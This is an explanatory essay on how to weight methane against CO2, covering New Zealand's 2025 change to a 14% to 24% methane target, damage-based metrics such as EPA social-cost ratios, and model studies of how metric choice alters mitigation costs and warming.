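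The range of 24% to 47% came from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Farm methane typically fell by that much between 2010 and 2050 in the scenarios that kept to the limit or overshot it only slightly. These were global figures from economic models, and the IPCC did not offer them as requirements for any country, so farmers had reason to ask why the range should apply to New Zealand.

After the 2023 election, the coalition agreement between the National Party and the smaller ACT party promised a review of the target against the principle of "no additional warming". In June 2024 the cabinet appointed a panel of five scientists to carry out the review. The panel included Collins and Frame, who had presented the CGTP for the IPCC, and Allen reviewed its report.

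### What "no additional warming" requires

Shadbolt, Frame and colleagues (2024), in *Methane science and target review*, measured emissions only in tonnes of methane, without an emission metric. They ran the climate model FaIR with and without New Zealand's biogenic methane and took the difference as that methane's contribution to warming. A path of future emissions passed the test if this contribution was no higher in 2050 than in 2017. The government specified the 2017 base year, which was already in the law.

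Holding emissions constant is not always enough to pass, because the deep ocean is still responding to methane from earlier decades. How much they have to fall depends on other countries. The more methane there is in the air, the less heat each extra tonne traps, so New Zealand's contribution shrinks if everyone else emits more. Other pollutants also affect how long methane lasts. The panel therefore tested each path against eight global scenarios from the IPCC:

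| Global scenario | Smallest cut that passes, below 2017 by 2050 |
| --- | --- |
| Rapid cuts, warming limited to about 1.5°C (SSP1-1.9) | 24% |
| Strong cuts, warming below 2°C (SSP1-2.6) | 14% |
| Middle of the road, closest to current emissions (SSP2-4.5) | 15% |
| Unequal world, climate action, methane lasts longer (SSP4-3.4) | 24% |
| Unequal world, weaker climate action (SSP4-6.0) | 11% |
| Three scenarios with high emissions (SSP3-7.0, SSP5-3.4, SSP5-8.5) | 1% |

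So the same principle, base year and climate model can require cuts of anywhere from 1% to 24%. In the high-emission scenarios, New Zealand would meet the requirement by staying at its 2022 level. The panel concluded that cuts of 14% to 15% would be enough unless global emissions fall rapidly in the next couple of decades.

The result is fairly robust to errors in the data. Raising or lowering the whole record of New Zealand's methane by 16% made no material difference. Earlier studies found similar figures. One, paid for by farming bodies, gave 27% below 2020 levels if the world cuts its emissions steeply and 15% if it follows a middle path.

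It depends much more on how the question is posed. Under the 1.5°C scenario, passing the test in 2050 requires a 24% cut, but many paths with a 10% cut pass by 2100, because their warming rises above the 2017 level and then falls back. Under the highest-emission scenario, constant emissions pass in 2050, but even a 15% cut fails in 2100. A 1990 base year would also allow less warming and require deeper cuts, because New Zealand's emissions rose from 1990 until the mid-2000s.

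Ministers also had to choose whether to base the target on the global emissions they expect or the emissions they want. The 2019 law aims to limit warming to 1.5°C, which points to a 24% cut in methane. But the panel noted that the world emitted 39 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2023, against 32 billion in the 1.5°C scenario. Assuming the likelier scenario gives a smaller methane cut, partly because other countries are failing to cut their own emissions. The physics is sound, but this is a strange rule for sharing effort, since every country that followed it would ask less of itself when others cut too little.

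Kristen Green, a climate policy analyst, anticipated much of this in June 2024, when she calculated that the "no additional warming" principle could produce a target close to the existing one under a 1.5°C limit, according to Carbon News' *‘No additional warming’ for methane target* (2024). The panel's 24% is the lower end of the 2019 range. A cut at the upper end, 47%, would go beyond stabilising warming and reduce the country's contribution below its present level.

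### From the panel's report to the 2025 Act

The panel described what the principle requires but did not recommend it. Its terms of reference excluded the question of whether to adopt it. New Zealand's independent Climate Change Commission must review the 2050 target every five years. In November 2024 it advised a tougher target, with methane 35% to 47% below 2017 levels by 2050 and net emissions of the other gases at minus 20 Mt of CO2-equivalent. It cited new science on the effects of climate change, action by other countries and fairness between generations.

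The government rejected most of this advice. The Ministry for the Environment's *Government Response to the Climate Change Commission Report* (2025) lists five options, including a flat 14% methane reduction, a flat 24% reduction and the Commission's package. Ministers chose a range of 14% to 24% and kept the net-zero target for the other gases.

New Zealand's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* was introduced in Parliament on 8 December and passed every stage on 9 December. The government held no public consultation. The Act keeps the 10% cut for 2030 and requires a new review of the 2050 figure, with a report by the end of 2040. That review must consider the latest science on "no additional warming", the progress of New Zealand and its trading partners, and whether a single percentage would be better than a range.

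The government can aim for either end of the range. The lower end, 14%, matches the panel's result for a world that stays below 2°C. In the panel's middle-of-the-road scenario, which is closest to current emissions, the smallest cut that satisfied the principle was 15%, so a 14% cut would fall just short. The difference is within the panel's margin of error.

Waiting until 2040 carries a bigger risk. If other countries cut emissions faster than expected, New Zealand would learn that it needs a 24% cut with ten years left to make it. Laura Revell, a member of the panel, told New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), that the new target would still ensure no warming above the 2017 level, but that steeper cuts might be needed in future.

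### Whether holding warming steady is enough

The government's main reason for the change was economic. Farming, forestry and fishing produce about a tenth of the country's GDP and more than four-fifths of its goods exports. Officials estimated from modelling that the Commission's package would leave GDP 2.2% lower in 2050 and farm output 17% lower than under the 2019 targets. They also judged that existing technology and policies could cut methane by 14% to 24%, while following the Commission's advice would need major new policies.

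The GDP figure is weaker evidence about methane than it looks. It covers the whole package, including the move from net zero to 20 Mt below zero for the other gases, and the published response doesn't give methane's share of the loss. The figure also doesn't show how soon farmers will get cheaper ways to cut methane. Bloomberg's *New Zealand emerging as global laboratory for climate-friendly cows* describes a stomach capsule that can reduce a cow's methane by as much as 70% and was close to approval in 2026.

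Farmers' case is about fairness as well as cost. Net zero for CO2 stops a power company from adding warming but doesn't make it undo the warming it has already caused. Farmers who hold their methane warming steady also add no further warming, so they ask why the law should demand more of them. Shadbolt and colleagues use the same comparison to answer the complaint that the principle "grandparents" past methane. They say that net-zero CO2 also leaves past warming in place, and that reducing warming requires going further with either gas.

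Critics think freezing methane warming is the wrong goal. Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *Methane Matters* (2024), a press release on another report by Green, argues that the principle would let New Zealand keep its current share of methane warming when the IPCC calls for deep cuts. In 2025, climate scientists from several countries warned Prime Minister Christopher Luxon in an open letter that the principle would allow high emissions to continue. Whether a country's past emissions should entitle it to a larger share is a separate argument about grandfathering, and it depends partly on New Zealand's high methane emissions per person.

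The farmers' comparison with CO2 is a valid objection to the 2019 law, which let CO2 emitters stop at net zero but aimed for methane cuts that would lower warming. It doesn't apply to the Commission's advice, under which both groups would have to do more than hold warming steady, or to the government's version, under which neither would. Both packages treat the two groups alike in this respect, so the choice between them depends on whether New Zealand should help to lower temperatures.

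Methane cuts are an effective way to do that. By the joint statement's formula, deepening New Zealand's cut from 24% to 47% would lower the temperature about as much as removing 790 Mt of CO2 from the air, or about 40 years of removals at the 20 Mt a year the Commission wanted. The effect is only about 0.0003°C, because the country emits 0.35% of human-caused methane. Revell correctly said that the change of target would have no discernible influence on global warming, but almost any country's target looks negligible on that scale.

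The larger worry is that other countries will copy New Zealand. Greenpeace's *NZ’s controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026) claims that 10 billion tonnes of emissions would go "unaccounted for" this decade if the world's ten largest meat and dairy exporters did so. That figure comes from a report Greenpeace commissioned on GWP\*, which Greenpeace treats as the same thing as "no additional warming". A national total under GWP\* can make a large steady source look small, but New Zealand's target is stated openly as a 14% cut from 2017 in tonnes of methane, so Greenpeace's objection is better aimed at the size of the cut than at the accounting.

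### The exchange rate returns in budgets and pledges

New Zealand removed the exchange rate from its 2050 target only. It still needs one to compare its target with those of other countries, most of which aim for net zero across all gases. With methane at its usual weight of 28, the three versions of the target come out as follows:

| Target for 2050 | Methane, Mt | Methane, Mt of CO2-equivalent | Other gases, Mt of CO2-equivalent | All gases |
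| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 law | 0.72 to 1.03 | 20.2 to 29.0 | 0 | 20.2 to 29.0 |
| Commission's advice | 0.72 to 0.88 | 20.2 to 24.8 | −20 | 0.2 to 4.8 |
| 2025 Act | 1.03 to 1.17 | 29.0 to 32.8 | 0 | 29.0 to 32.8 |

At its toughest, the Commission's package amounts to almost exactly net zero emissions across all gases under GWP100. Officials considered this an advantage because it would put New Zealand in line with comparable countries.

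The weight also matters for the country's emissions budgets, which cap all gases together over five years. If farmers cut less methane, somebody else has to cut 28 tonnes of CO2 for every tonne of the shortfall, or the government has to loosen the cap. Plans for the 2031 to 2035 budget already fell about 9 Mt short. The Ministry for the Environment said the gap could double to 18.4 Mt if the government aims at the weak end of the new methane range. The ministry acknowledged that this might shift the burden to industries in the emissions trading scheme, which doesn't cover farm methane.

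The same conflict affects the Paris pledge, in which New Zealand promised to halve its emissions across all gases by 2030. Federated Farmers (2026), the main farming lobby, complains that this goes far beyond what is needed to stop methane from causing further warming. It wants split-gas targets for both the pledge and the budgets. Other industries would then not have to make up for methane, but the country's total effort would fall unless the government tightened one of the two targets.

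Even the weaker target may be hard to reach. The government assumed existing policies would cut methane by about 25% by 2050, slightly more than the new range requires. But the Otago Daily Times' *NZ now at risk of missing all climate targets* reports that in July 2026 the Commission found the country off track for the 10% cut due in 2030. The government had dropped its plan to put a price on farm emissions, and the Commission thought some official projections were unrealistic.

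### After the 2026 election

The election of 7 November 2026 left the target's future uncertain. National, ACT and New Zealand First, the parties that passed the 2025 Act, won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Their most likely partner is Opportunity, a new centrist party with seven seats. Greenpeace's *Opportunity climate policy a step in the right direction* (2026) says that the party promised to bring methane targets back in line with the Commission's advice.

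Its demands in the coalition talks are more modest. News Wire's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom* (2026), an article written by AI from RNZ's reporting, quotes the party's leader, Qiulae Wong, describing her minimum as "largely about preserving the status quo". She means staying in the Paris Agreement and keeping the Commission. The 14% to 24% range is now part of the status quo, so it could easily survive.

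ACT wants to abolish the Commission and would stay in the Paris Agreement only if New Zealand changed its pledge. Its agriculture spokesman has proposed separate targets for methane and long-lived gases, as Uruguay has. New Zealand First wants to leave the agreement, while National wants to stay. On 5 December a recount in one district left the coalition a seat short, and Reuters reported in *Recount confirms Labour as winner in tightly contested NZ electorate* that another recount was still under way. Until the parties agree on a government, the Act of 2025 and the pledge for all gases stand.

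### Ireland's "temperature neutrality"

Ireland, which also has large dairy and beef herds, is having a similar argument without a split-gas law. Its carbon budgets add all gases together under GWP100. In late 2024 the Climate Change Advisory Council, which proposes those budgets, based its plans for the 2030s on reaching "temperature neutrality" by 2050, the point at which the country's total emissions stop adding to warming. This goal is easier to meet than net zero for all gases, because a country can keep emitting a good deal of methane as long as the amount is slowly falling. Supporters consider it a fair reading of a temperature goal, but critics say it lets a country with a large herd treat its high emissions as the baseline.

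Irish farmers have followed New Zealand's debate, and the Irish Farmers Journal covered the panel's findings. But Ireland's goal of temperature neutrality is looser in one way. It covers all gases at once, so a country could use the cooling from falling methane to offset continuing CO2 emissions. New Zealand applies "no additional warming" to methane alone and requires the other gases to reach net zero separately.

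## The case for weighting gases by economic damage

The metrics described so far compare gases by something physical, such as trapped heat or temperature. Many economists think a weight should compare the harm the gases do. If one more tonne of methane costs the world ten times as much as one more tonne of CO2, it is worth spending up to ten times as much to prevent it. A weight of 30 or 80 would then lead governments to spend too much on methane and too little on CO2. Even with separate targets, a government that taxes both gases, or compares the cost of a methane rule with its benefits, still has to value each gas.

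The social cost of a gas is the money value of all the extra damage that one more tonne causes, from the year of release onwards. Economists reduce later damage by a discount rate, a yearly percentage, to compare it with damage today. The global damage potential is the social cost of a gas divided by the social cost of CO2, and it serves as the weight:

social cost = ∫ extra damage in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t dt

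global damage potential = social cost of methane ÷ social cost of CO2

Here r is the discount rate. The extra damage comes from a damage function, which turns warming into lost income. A common choice is:

damage in a year = a × T² × Y

T is the warming so far, Y is the world's economic output and a is a constant that sets how severe the damage is. Because T is squared, the same extra warming does more harm in a hotter world. Warming from 1°C to 1.1°C adds 0.21 × a × Y in damage, while warming from 3°C to 3.1°C adds 0.61 × a × Y, nearly three times as much.

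The constant a appears in the social cost of both gases, so it cancels when one cost is divided by the other. Two economists who disagree about how bad climate change will be can still agree on methane's weight, as long as they agree on how the damage grows over time.

### The early papers

Richard Schmalensee, an MIT economist who had dealt with climate policy on the US Council of Economic Advisers, objected in *Comparing Greenhouse Gases for Policy Purposes* (1993) that no economic theory supports the GWP's sudden cut-off at the end of its time horizon. He thought 100 years looked reasonable only because it fell between 20 and 500, a trick he knew from White House memos.

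Other researchers had already proposed discounting the trapped heat instead of ignoring it after a cutoff date. Schmalensee thought this was equally arbitrary, because people discount money or wellbeing and there is no principled way to choose a discount rate for watts. He quoted his colleague Richard Eckaus, who had compared adding up radiative forcing from different years to adding apples and oranges.

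He then showed when the physical short cut is legitimate. Suppose the harm from an extra unit of forcing grows by g per cent a year, for instance because the world gets richer. The ratio of damages then equals a ratio of discounted forcings:

weight = ∫ RF of methane (t) × e^(−(r − g)t) dt ÷ ∫ RF of CO2 (t) × e^(−(r − g)t) dt

What matters is the net rate, r − g. An economist who discounts at 3% and expects the harm to grow by 2% a year has a net rate of 1%. With the IPCC's decay curve for CO2 and its 2021 values for non-fossil methane, the formula gives approximately:

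| Net rate, r − g | Methane's weight |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 16 |
| 1% | 26 |
| 2% | 41 |
| 3% | 52 |
| 8% | 81 |

GWP100 for this methane is 27.0, which corresponds to a net rate of about 1%. GWP20 is 79.7, which corresponds to nearly 8%.

Schmalensee warned that even this index might not be good enough for policy. It fails if a gas does harm or good in ways other than warming, as CO2 does by helping some plants grow. The severity of climate damage then no longer cancels out of the index. His formula also ignores uncertainty. He suspected that a full analysis would put more emphasis on CO2, because cutting a long-lived gas early is insurance in case we later learn that climate change is worse than expected.

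Other researchers developed the idea in the following years, including Milind Kandlikar, who worked on weights derived from damage and from policy targets. *A welfare-based index for assessing environmental effects of greenhouse-gas emissions* (Hammitt, Jain and colleagues, 1996) calculated a damage ratio under a range of scenarios and found values broadly similar to the GWPs, with similar uncertainty. Hammitt and colleagues preferred the damage ratio because they expected research to reduce its uncertainty more than that of the GWPs.

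### The ratio in official US figures

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the social cost of three gases in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). It began with projections of population, income and emissions to 2300 and used the climate model FaIR to find the extra warming from one more tonne of each gas. It then converted the warming into money with three damage estimates and averaged the results. The discount rate depends on economic growth, starting near 1.5%, 2.0% or 2.5% and falling over time.

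The figures for a tonne released in 2030, in 2020 dollars, give these ratios:

| Starting discount rate | Social cost of CO2 | Social cost of methane | Ratio | Ratio as a share of GWP100 (29.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | $144 | $1,924 | 13.4 | 45% |
| 2.0% | $230 | $2,403 | 10.4 | 35% |
| 1.5% | $384 | $3,169 | 8.3 | 28% |

The shares are slightly higher, at 31% to 49%, when measured against the GWP100 of non-fossil methane. At 2%, the ratio is close to 10.0, the IPCC's 500-year GWP for fossil methane.

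Suppose a company cuts one tonne of methane in 2030 and emits 29.8 extra tonnes of CO2, as GWP100 allows. At the 2% discount rate, the methane cut prevents $2,403 of damage and the extra CO2 causes $6,854, so the trade increases total damage by about $4,450.

A lower discount rate gives more weight to future generations, but it lowers methane's weight relative to CO2 because most of CO2's damage comes late. Lowering the rate from 2.5% to 1.5% raises the social cost of CO2 by 167% and that of methane by 65%. A government that adopts the lower rate should cut methane more than before, but it should increase its CO2 cuts much more.

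The gap is specific to methane. For nitrous oxide, EPA's three ratios run from 269 to 311, a range that includes its GWP100 of 273. Nitrous oxide is long-lived, and its damage is spread over time much more like that of CO2.

Methane's ratio also rises with the year of release. At the 2% rate it is 8.5 for 2020, 10.4 for 2030, 13.7 for 2050 and 16.7 for 2080. Methane does most of its harm within a few decades, so a tonne released later does that harm in a hotter and richer world. The social cost of CO2 rises more slowly because a tonne released in 2020 is still causing damage in that later world.

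EPA's figures leave out a lot, including most damage from extreme weather and tipping points, and the agency thinks they are probably too low. The effect of these omissions on the ratio is harder to predict. Methane helps form ground-level ozone, which harms health, so counting that harm would raise methane's weight, but counting the damage from ocean acidification caused by CO2 would lower it.

### The discount rate implied by GWP100

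Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, looked for the discount rate that makes the damage ratio equal to a given GWP. They added a pulse of methane and a pulse of CO2 to a standard emissions scenario, calculated the extra warming, and applied the squared damage function above with a published projection of economic growth. They then discounted the damage up to 2500 and looked for the GWP time horizon that gives the same ratio.

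They repeated this for 972 combinations of assumptions about growth, emissions, climate sensitivity and the damage function. A 100-year horizon matched a discount rate of 3.3%, with the middle half of the results between 2.7% and 4.1%. A 20-year horizon matched 12.6%. A million dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $39,000 today at 3.3% and $7 at 12.6%.

Economic growth has the largest effect on the result. Between the lowest and highest growth rates Sarofim and Giordano tested, the estimated weight of methane changes by a factor of about two. The power of T in the damage function changes it by a factor of 1.6. When they held the world's output constant, as earlier researchers had done, GWP100 matched a discount rate of only 1.2%. That is close to the 1% in the table of net rates and supports Schmalensee's point that a discount rate means little without a stated growth rate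 for the damage.

They concluded that 100 years was a reasonable horizon, given the 3% discount rate that the US government often used. At that rate their damage ratio for methane was 24.8, against a GWP100 of about 28 at the time. EPA's later ratios are much lower, partly because the agency starts from lower discount rates that decline over time. The two models also differ in their damage estimates and growth projections. Still, GWP100 looked about right for methane at a 3% discount rate but looks too high at 2%.

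Opponents of GWP20 cite the 12.6% figure. Skeptical Science's *Using a 20-year period for comparing methane to CO2* argues that hardly any policy decision today uses a discount rate that high. This is a strong argument against someone who accepts the squared damage function and wants to trade methane for CO2. It is weaker against someone who fears a tipping point in the next 20 years, because they see the damage differently and may not discount the future steeply.

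When Sarofim and Giordano added damage from the speed of warming, methane's weight rose by only 2.4% in their central case. In their lowest emissions scenario, it rose by 53%, and the horizon that matches a 3% discount rate fell from 94 years to 54. So the case for a shorter horizon is strongest when emissions are falling fast, but even then the matching horizon is well above 20 years.

### The cheapest route to a temperature limit

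Some economists avoid putting a price on damage by taking a temperature limit as given and looking for the cheapest way to stay under it. The weight, called the global cost potential, is the price on methane emissions divided by the price on CO2 emissions, where the two prices together would meet the limit at the lowest cost. EPA warns against confusing such prices with social costs, because they measure the cost of meeting a limit, not the harm from exceeding it.

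The best-known version is by Alan Manne of Stanford University and Richard Richels of the Electric Power Research Institute. In *An alternative approach to establishing trade-offs among greenhouse gases* (2001), they objected that the GWP accounts for neither damage nor the cost of cutting emissions. According to Stanford News Service's *Got methane?*, Manne thought people could price potatoes and timber but would never agree on "how much an otter is worth", so he proposed a limit on warming instead, such as 3 degrees by 2100.

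Manne and Richels put the limit into a computer model of the climate and the economy, which searched for the cheapest mix of cuts. Methane's weight started low and rose as the deadline approached, as it does under a GTP with a fixed target year. David Bradford, a Princeton economist, discussed the proposal in *Time, money and tradeoffs*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*. The IPCC (2007) recommended the commentary as an overview of the economics of such weights.

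These prices come from large models that few outsiders can check. Johansson (2009), in *Economics vs. Physical-based Metrics for Relative Greenhouse Gas Valuations*, showed that a much simpler formula comes close:

weight = ∫ ΔT from methane (t) × e^(−rt) dt ÷ ∫ ΔT from CO2 (t) × e^(−rt) dt

Both integrals start in the year the world reaches the limit, because warming before then doesn't break it. The formula needs only the physics, that year and a discount rate. It differs from the GTP in counting all the years after the limit is reached instead of one chosen year. With a discount rate of 3% and a limit reached in 2060, the temperature formula used earlier for the GTP gives these approximate weights for fossil methane:

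| Year of release | Johansson's formula | GTP for 2060 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 12 | 23 |
| 2040 | 22 | 53 |
| 2050 | 37 | 93 |
| 2060 and later | 54 | above 100, then a new target year |

The weight rises more gently than the GTP and doesn't drop suddenly in the target year. Once the world has reached the limit, Johansson's formula reduces to a ratio of discounted forcings like Schmalensee's, with a net rate equal to the discount rate, so the last figure is close to the 52 in the earlier table.

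A temperature limit is still a judgement about damage. Sarofim and Giordano point out that, in economic terms, setting one amounts to assuming that damage is zero below the limit and infinite above it. Few people believe this literally, but governments have agreed on a limit, while they have not agreed on any damage function.

### Open and hidden value choices

Many climate scientists would rather keep economics out of the weight. Damage is the last step in the chain that starts with emissions, so a damage weight includes the uncertainty of every earlier step and adds disputes over how societies adapt and how much people care about later generations. The GWP requires only one contested choice, the time horizon, which is explicit. Tanaka and colleagues distinguish two readings of the metric, as a comparison of effects on the climate and as a tool for choosing the cheapest cuts, and deliberately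 keep to the first.

Economists reply that a government that trades gases at GWP100 acts as if it had picked a discount rate and a path of future damage, whether or not anyone discussed them. Manne said the negotiators who chose the GWP "wanted to end the argument," but that "it doesn't end the argument."

The reply holds for trading and for rules that compare costs with benefits, but it is less convincing when a government uses the GWP only to publish a total. Stating every value openly also doesn't necessarily make a weight easier to agree on. A 100-year horizon leaves its discount rate implicit, which may be one reason countries with different views of the future could accept it.

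The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, objected more harshly in comments to EPA (CEI 2023). It called social-cost estimates too speculative and "too easily manipulated for political purposes", and complained that officials had inflated them by using discount rates below market rates. This objection has less force against a ratio of social costs than against a price, because lower discount rates raise the social cost of both carbon dioxide and methane but reduce methane's weight.

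Recent American history supports the worry about politics, however. US agencies began counting the social cost of CO2 regularly after a federal court ruled in 2008 that its value was "certainly not zero", and a working group of agencies set common figures from 2009. President Trump disbanded the group in 2017. For the next few years EPA tried to count only damage inside the United States, with discount rates of 3% and 7%. President Biden restored the group in 2021, and it set an interim figure of $51 a tonne. EPA's 2023 figure was $190, an increase that Mondaq's *The social cost of greenhouse gas emissions* attributes largely to a lower discount rate and better science.

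On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump disbanded the group again. His executive order, *Unleashing American Energy*, also withdrew the group's documents and directed EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal permits and regulations. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse-gas emissions except where a law required it.

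Revised damage estimates also changed methane's weight relative to CO2. The working group's 2021 figures, $1,500 for methane and $51 for CO2 at a 3% discount rate, gave a ratio of 29, almost the same as GWP100. EPA's 2023 figures for the same emission year, at a 2% rate, gave 8.5. A carbon market could not easily absorb a drop of more than two-thirds in a single revision, so the damage ratio is more useful for checking the weight a treaty uses than for replacing it. By EPA's figures, GWP100 overweights methane by a factor of two to almost four.

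## Does the choice of metric change global warming or its cost?

Most economists who have modelled the choice of metric find that giving methane two to four times its proper weight would only slightly raise the world's total cost of reaching a climate target. They use integrated assessment models, like the one Manne and Richels used, to find the cheapest way to reach the target when companies everywhere compare gases by one metric. They then change the metric, keep the target and compare the total costs.

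The results depend on keeping the target fixed. Most governments instead promise an emissions total in CO2-equivalent, so changing the metric changes how much warming their promises allow.

### The same target under different weights

*How climate metrics affect global mitigation strategies and costs* (Harmsen, van den Berg and colleagues, 2016) ran four models with total radiative forcing in 2100 limited to 3.7 or 2.8 watts per square metre, which corresponds to roughly 2.5°C or 2°C of warming. Forcing could go higher before 2100. The table gives the range across the four models of the change in total cost up to 2100, compared with using Kyoto's methane weight of 21.

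| Metric | Methane's weight | Cost change, 2.5°C target | Cost change, 2°C target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GWP100, 2007 values | 25 | −1.4% to +0.2% | −1.9% to +0.3% |
| GWP20 | 72 | −5.7% to +2.6% | −2.2% to +2.0% |
| GTP for the year 2100 | 0.8 in 2010, rising to 102 | −2.0% to +1.4% | −4.7% to +5.3% |
| GTP100 | 0.4 | +5.6% to +39.2% | +7.3% to +89.6% |

Raising methane's weight from 21 to 72 changed the average cost by half a per cent at most. Only the 100-year GTP was expensive in every model, and that result is exaggerated because Harmsen and colleagues used a methane weight of 0.4, a tenth of the IPCC's 2013 value of 4. They expected a higher weight to lower the cost.

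Studies with higher GTP values still find extra costs, but smaller ones. Reisinger and Stroombergen (2011), in *Implications of alternative metrics to account for non-CO2 GHG emissions*, used MESSAGE, one of the same four models, with limits of 450 and 550 parts per million of CO2-equivalent in 2100. The 100-year GTP raised global costs by 5% to 20% compared with GWP100. A GTP aimed at 2100, which raised methane's weight from about 7 to well over 100 by the end, lowered costs by 4% to 5%.

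Very long horizons raise costs for the same reason the 100-year GTP does. *Impact of the choice of emission metric on greenhouse gas abatement* (van den Berg, Hof and colleagues, 2015) found that using the 500-year GWP added about 20% to the cost of meeting a target of 3.5 watts per square metre. Sarofim and Giordano report that, in the same study, costs under GWP20 and GWP100 were within 4% of each other.

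In *Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement using flexible greenhouse gas metrics*, Tanaka, Boucher and colleagues (2020) compared the cost of using each metric with the cost of the cheapest possible path. Using GWP100 cost 1.4% more than the cheapest path if warming rose to 2°C and stopped there. If warming overshot 1.5°C and did not return to it until 2150, GWP100 cost 4.0% more and GWP20 cost 10.9% more. GWP20 was more expensive than GWP100 on every path they tried.

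Overshoot makes the cheapest weight for methane swing widely. Without overshoot, the weight rises as it did in Manne and Richels's model, passing GWP100 after 2040 and settling near GWP50. With overshoot, it climbs above GWP20 just before the temperature returns to the limit, then drops abruptly. A fixed weight cannot follow these changes, and even the best single time horizon left an extra cost of 4.0%. Switching between GWP100, GWP50 and GWP20 at the right moments reduced this to 2.3%.

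Tanaka's team concluded that GWP100 is a good approximation for the next few decades, but that depends partly on the alternatives they allowed. When they added the 200- and 500-year GWPs, the model selected one of those first, so the cheapest weight for methane today is below GWP100's 28.

### Why a wrong weight can be cheap

Suppose CO2 cuts cost $100 a tonne and 28 is the right weight for methane given the target. Companies could prevent 100 million tonnes (Mt) of methane emissions at $500 a tonne, and another 20 Mt at $6,000 a tonne. With a weight of 28, cutting a tonne of methane is worth $2,800, so they make only the $500 cuts.

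- With a weight of 84, a tonne of methane is worth $8,400, so companies make the expensive cuts too. Each costs $6,000 and replaces CO2 cuts worth $2,800. The waste is $3,200 a tonne, or $64 billion in all.
- With a weight of 4, a tonne of methane is worth $400, so companies make no methane cuts. The world has to replace each $500 cut with $2,800 of CO2 cuts. The waste is $2,300 a tonne, or $230 billion.

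Setting methane's weight too low misses cheap cuts, whereas setting it too high wastes money only on the last, expensive ones. Reisinger and Stroombergen's cost estimates for farming fit this pattern. A quarter to a half of the possible cuts in farm emissions would save money, and in most regions no price, however high, would cut emissions by more than 14% to 28% in 2020. The model held demand for food fixed, though in reality people might also eat less beef as its price rose.

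When companies have made nearly all the methane cuts they can, a higher weight on methane reduces emissions little further. In one of the four models Harmsen and colleagues used, methane emissions were close to 210 Mt in 2100 under every metric except the 100-year GTP. Tanaka's team removed the limit on methane cuts when they calculated the cost of each metric, which probably explains part of the larger penalty they found for GWP20.

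The choice of metric changes the timing of methane cuts much more than the global cost. GWP20 brings the cuts forward, while a GTP aimed at 2100 delays them for decades and then, in most of the models, leads to the lowest methane emissions. CO2 emissions move the other way to compensate, but by a much smaller percentage, because there is so much more CO2 to cut. Van den Berg, Hof and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern in an earlier study, *Impact of Emission Metrics on Mitigation Scenarios*. Updating the 100-year values hardly changed the path of methane emissions, but switching to a 20- or 500-year time horizon clearly did.

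Discounting hides much of the cost of the delay. At the 5% rate Harmsen and colleagues used, a dollar spent in 2100 counts as about one cent in 2010. Reisinger and Stroombergen found that the GTP aimed at 2100 had the lowest total cost but caused a larger loss of GDP in 2100 than GWP100 did, so it would shift costs from people at the start of the century to people at the end.

Farmers can also gain or lose a great deal while the global cost stays the same. At $100 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, a farm that emits 30 tonnes of methane a year would owe $84,000 if methane's weight is 28, $252,000 if it is 84 and $12,000 if it is 4. If the farmer cannot cut those emissions, the payment only moves money from the farm to the government, so it doesn't add to the global cost. *Impact of greenhouse gas metrics on the quantification of agricultural emissions* (Reisinger and Ledgard, 2013), a study of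 New Zealand farms, found that the metric changes what farmers would pay under an emissions price but has little effect on which measures are most cost-effective for each farm.

### When the promise is a total instead of a temperature

In the comparison by Harmsen and colleagues, the choice of metric had little effect on temperature, largely because every run had to reach the same forcing in 2100. Peak warming under all the GWPs and the GTP for 2100 stayed within 0.04°C of the result with Kyoto's weights. The highest peak, under the 100-year GTP in one model, was about 0.1°C above that result.

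The same CO2-equivalent total can lead to different temperatures, depending on the mix of gases. Cain and colleagues cite a study that puts the difference at up to 0.17°C for Paris-compatible scenarios under GWP100. The paper on carbon credits finds that when a company emits methane and pays for CO2 removal, the planet is warmer for about 45 years than it would be without the trade, and cooler after that. Emitting CO2 and paying for a methane cut has the opposite effect.

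Net zero is the most important of these totals. The Paris Agreement calls for "a balance" between emissions and removals in the second half of the century but doesn't specify a metric. Some methane emissions will remain, and the metric determines how much CO2 the world will have to remove from the air to balance them.

The table describes a hypothetical world with zero net CO2 emissions and steady methane emissions of 200 Mt a year. It uses the IPCC's 2013 weights. The last column counts the methane's warming with the revised GWP* formula and assumes 0.4°C of warming for every trillion tonnes of CO2 emitted and the same amount of cooling for every trillion tonnes removed.

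| Metric used for net zero | CO2 removed each year, billion tonnes | Temperature change after 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GWP20 | 16.8 | 0.30°C cooler |
| GWP100 | 5.6 | 0.08°C cooler |
| GWP* | 1.6 | none |
| GTP100 | 0.8 | 0.02°C warmer |

GWP* necessarily gives no change because the same formula measures the warming, but Lynch and colleagues' tests in a climate model suggest the formula's error is small. The results for GWP100 and GWP* agree with *Implications of possible interpretations of ‘greenhouse gas balance’ in the Paris Agreement*, which adds that cooling under GWP100 is faster when short-lived gases make up more of the remaining emissions. The paper also warns that switching to another metric while keeping the same date for net zero could make the Paris texts inconsistent with one another.

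In this example, net zero under GWP100 takes four billion tonnes more CO2 removal a year than net zero under GWP*. At $100 a tonne, that is $400 billion a year, so once governments have promised net zero, the choice of metric can greatly change the global cost. Whether the extra money is wasted depends on how governments want the temperature to change. Cain and colleagues point out that more than a quarter of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with a low overshoot do not reach net zero under GWP100 this century, so reaching it isn't strictly necessary for that temperature goal.

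Supporters of net zero under GWP100 can answer that the world is likely to overshoot and will then need the cooling it would bring. Tanaka's model could not keep warming below 1.5°C without overshoot. In a later version, Tanaka and colleagues (2021) calculated that the temperature would peak 0.35°C above that limit in 2049 and return to it no earlier than 2085. Net zero under GWP* would only hold the temperature steady at its peak, so it would not bring warming back to 1.5°C.

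### How the results weaken

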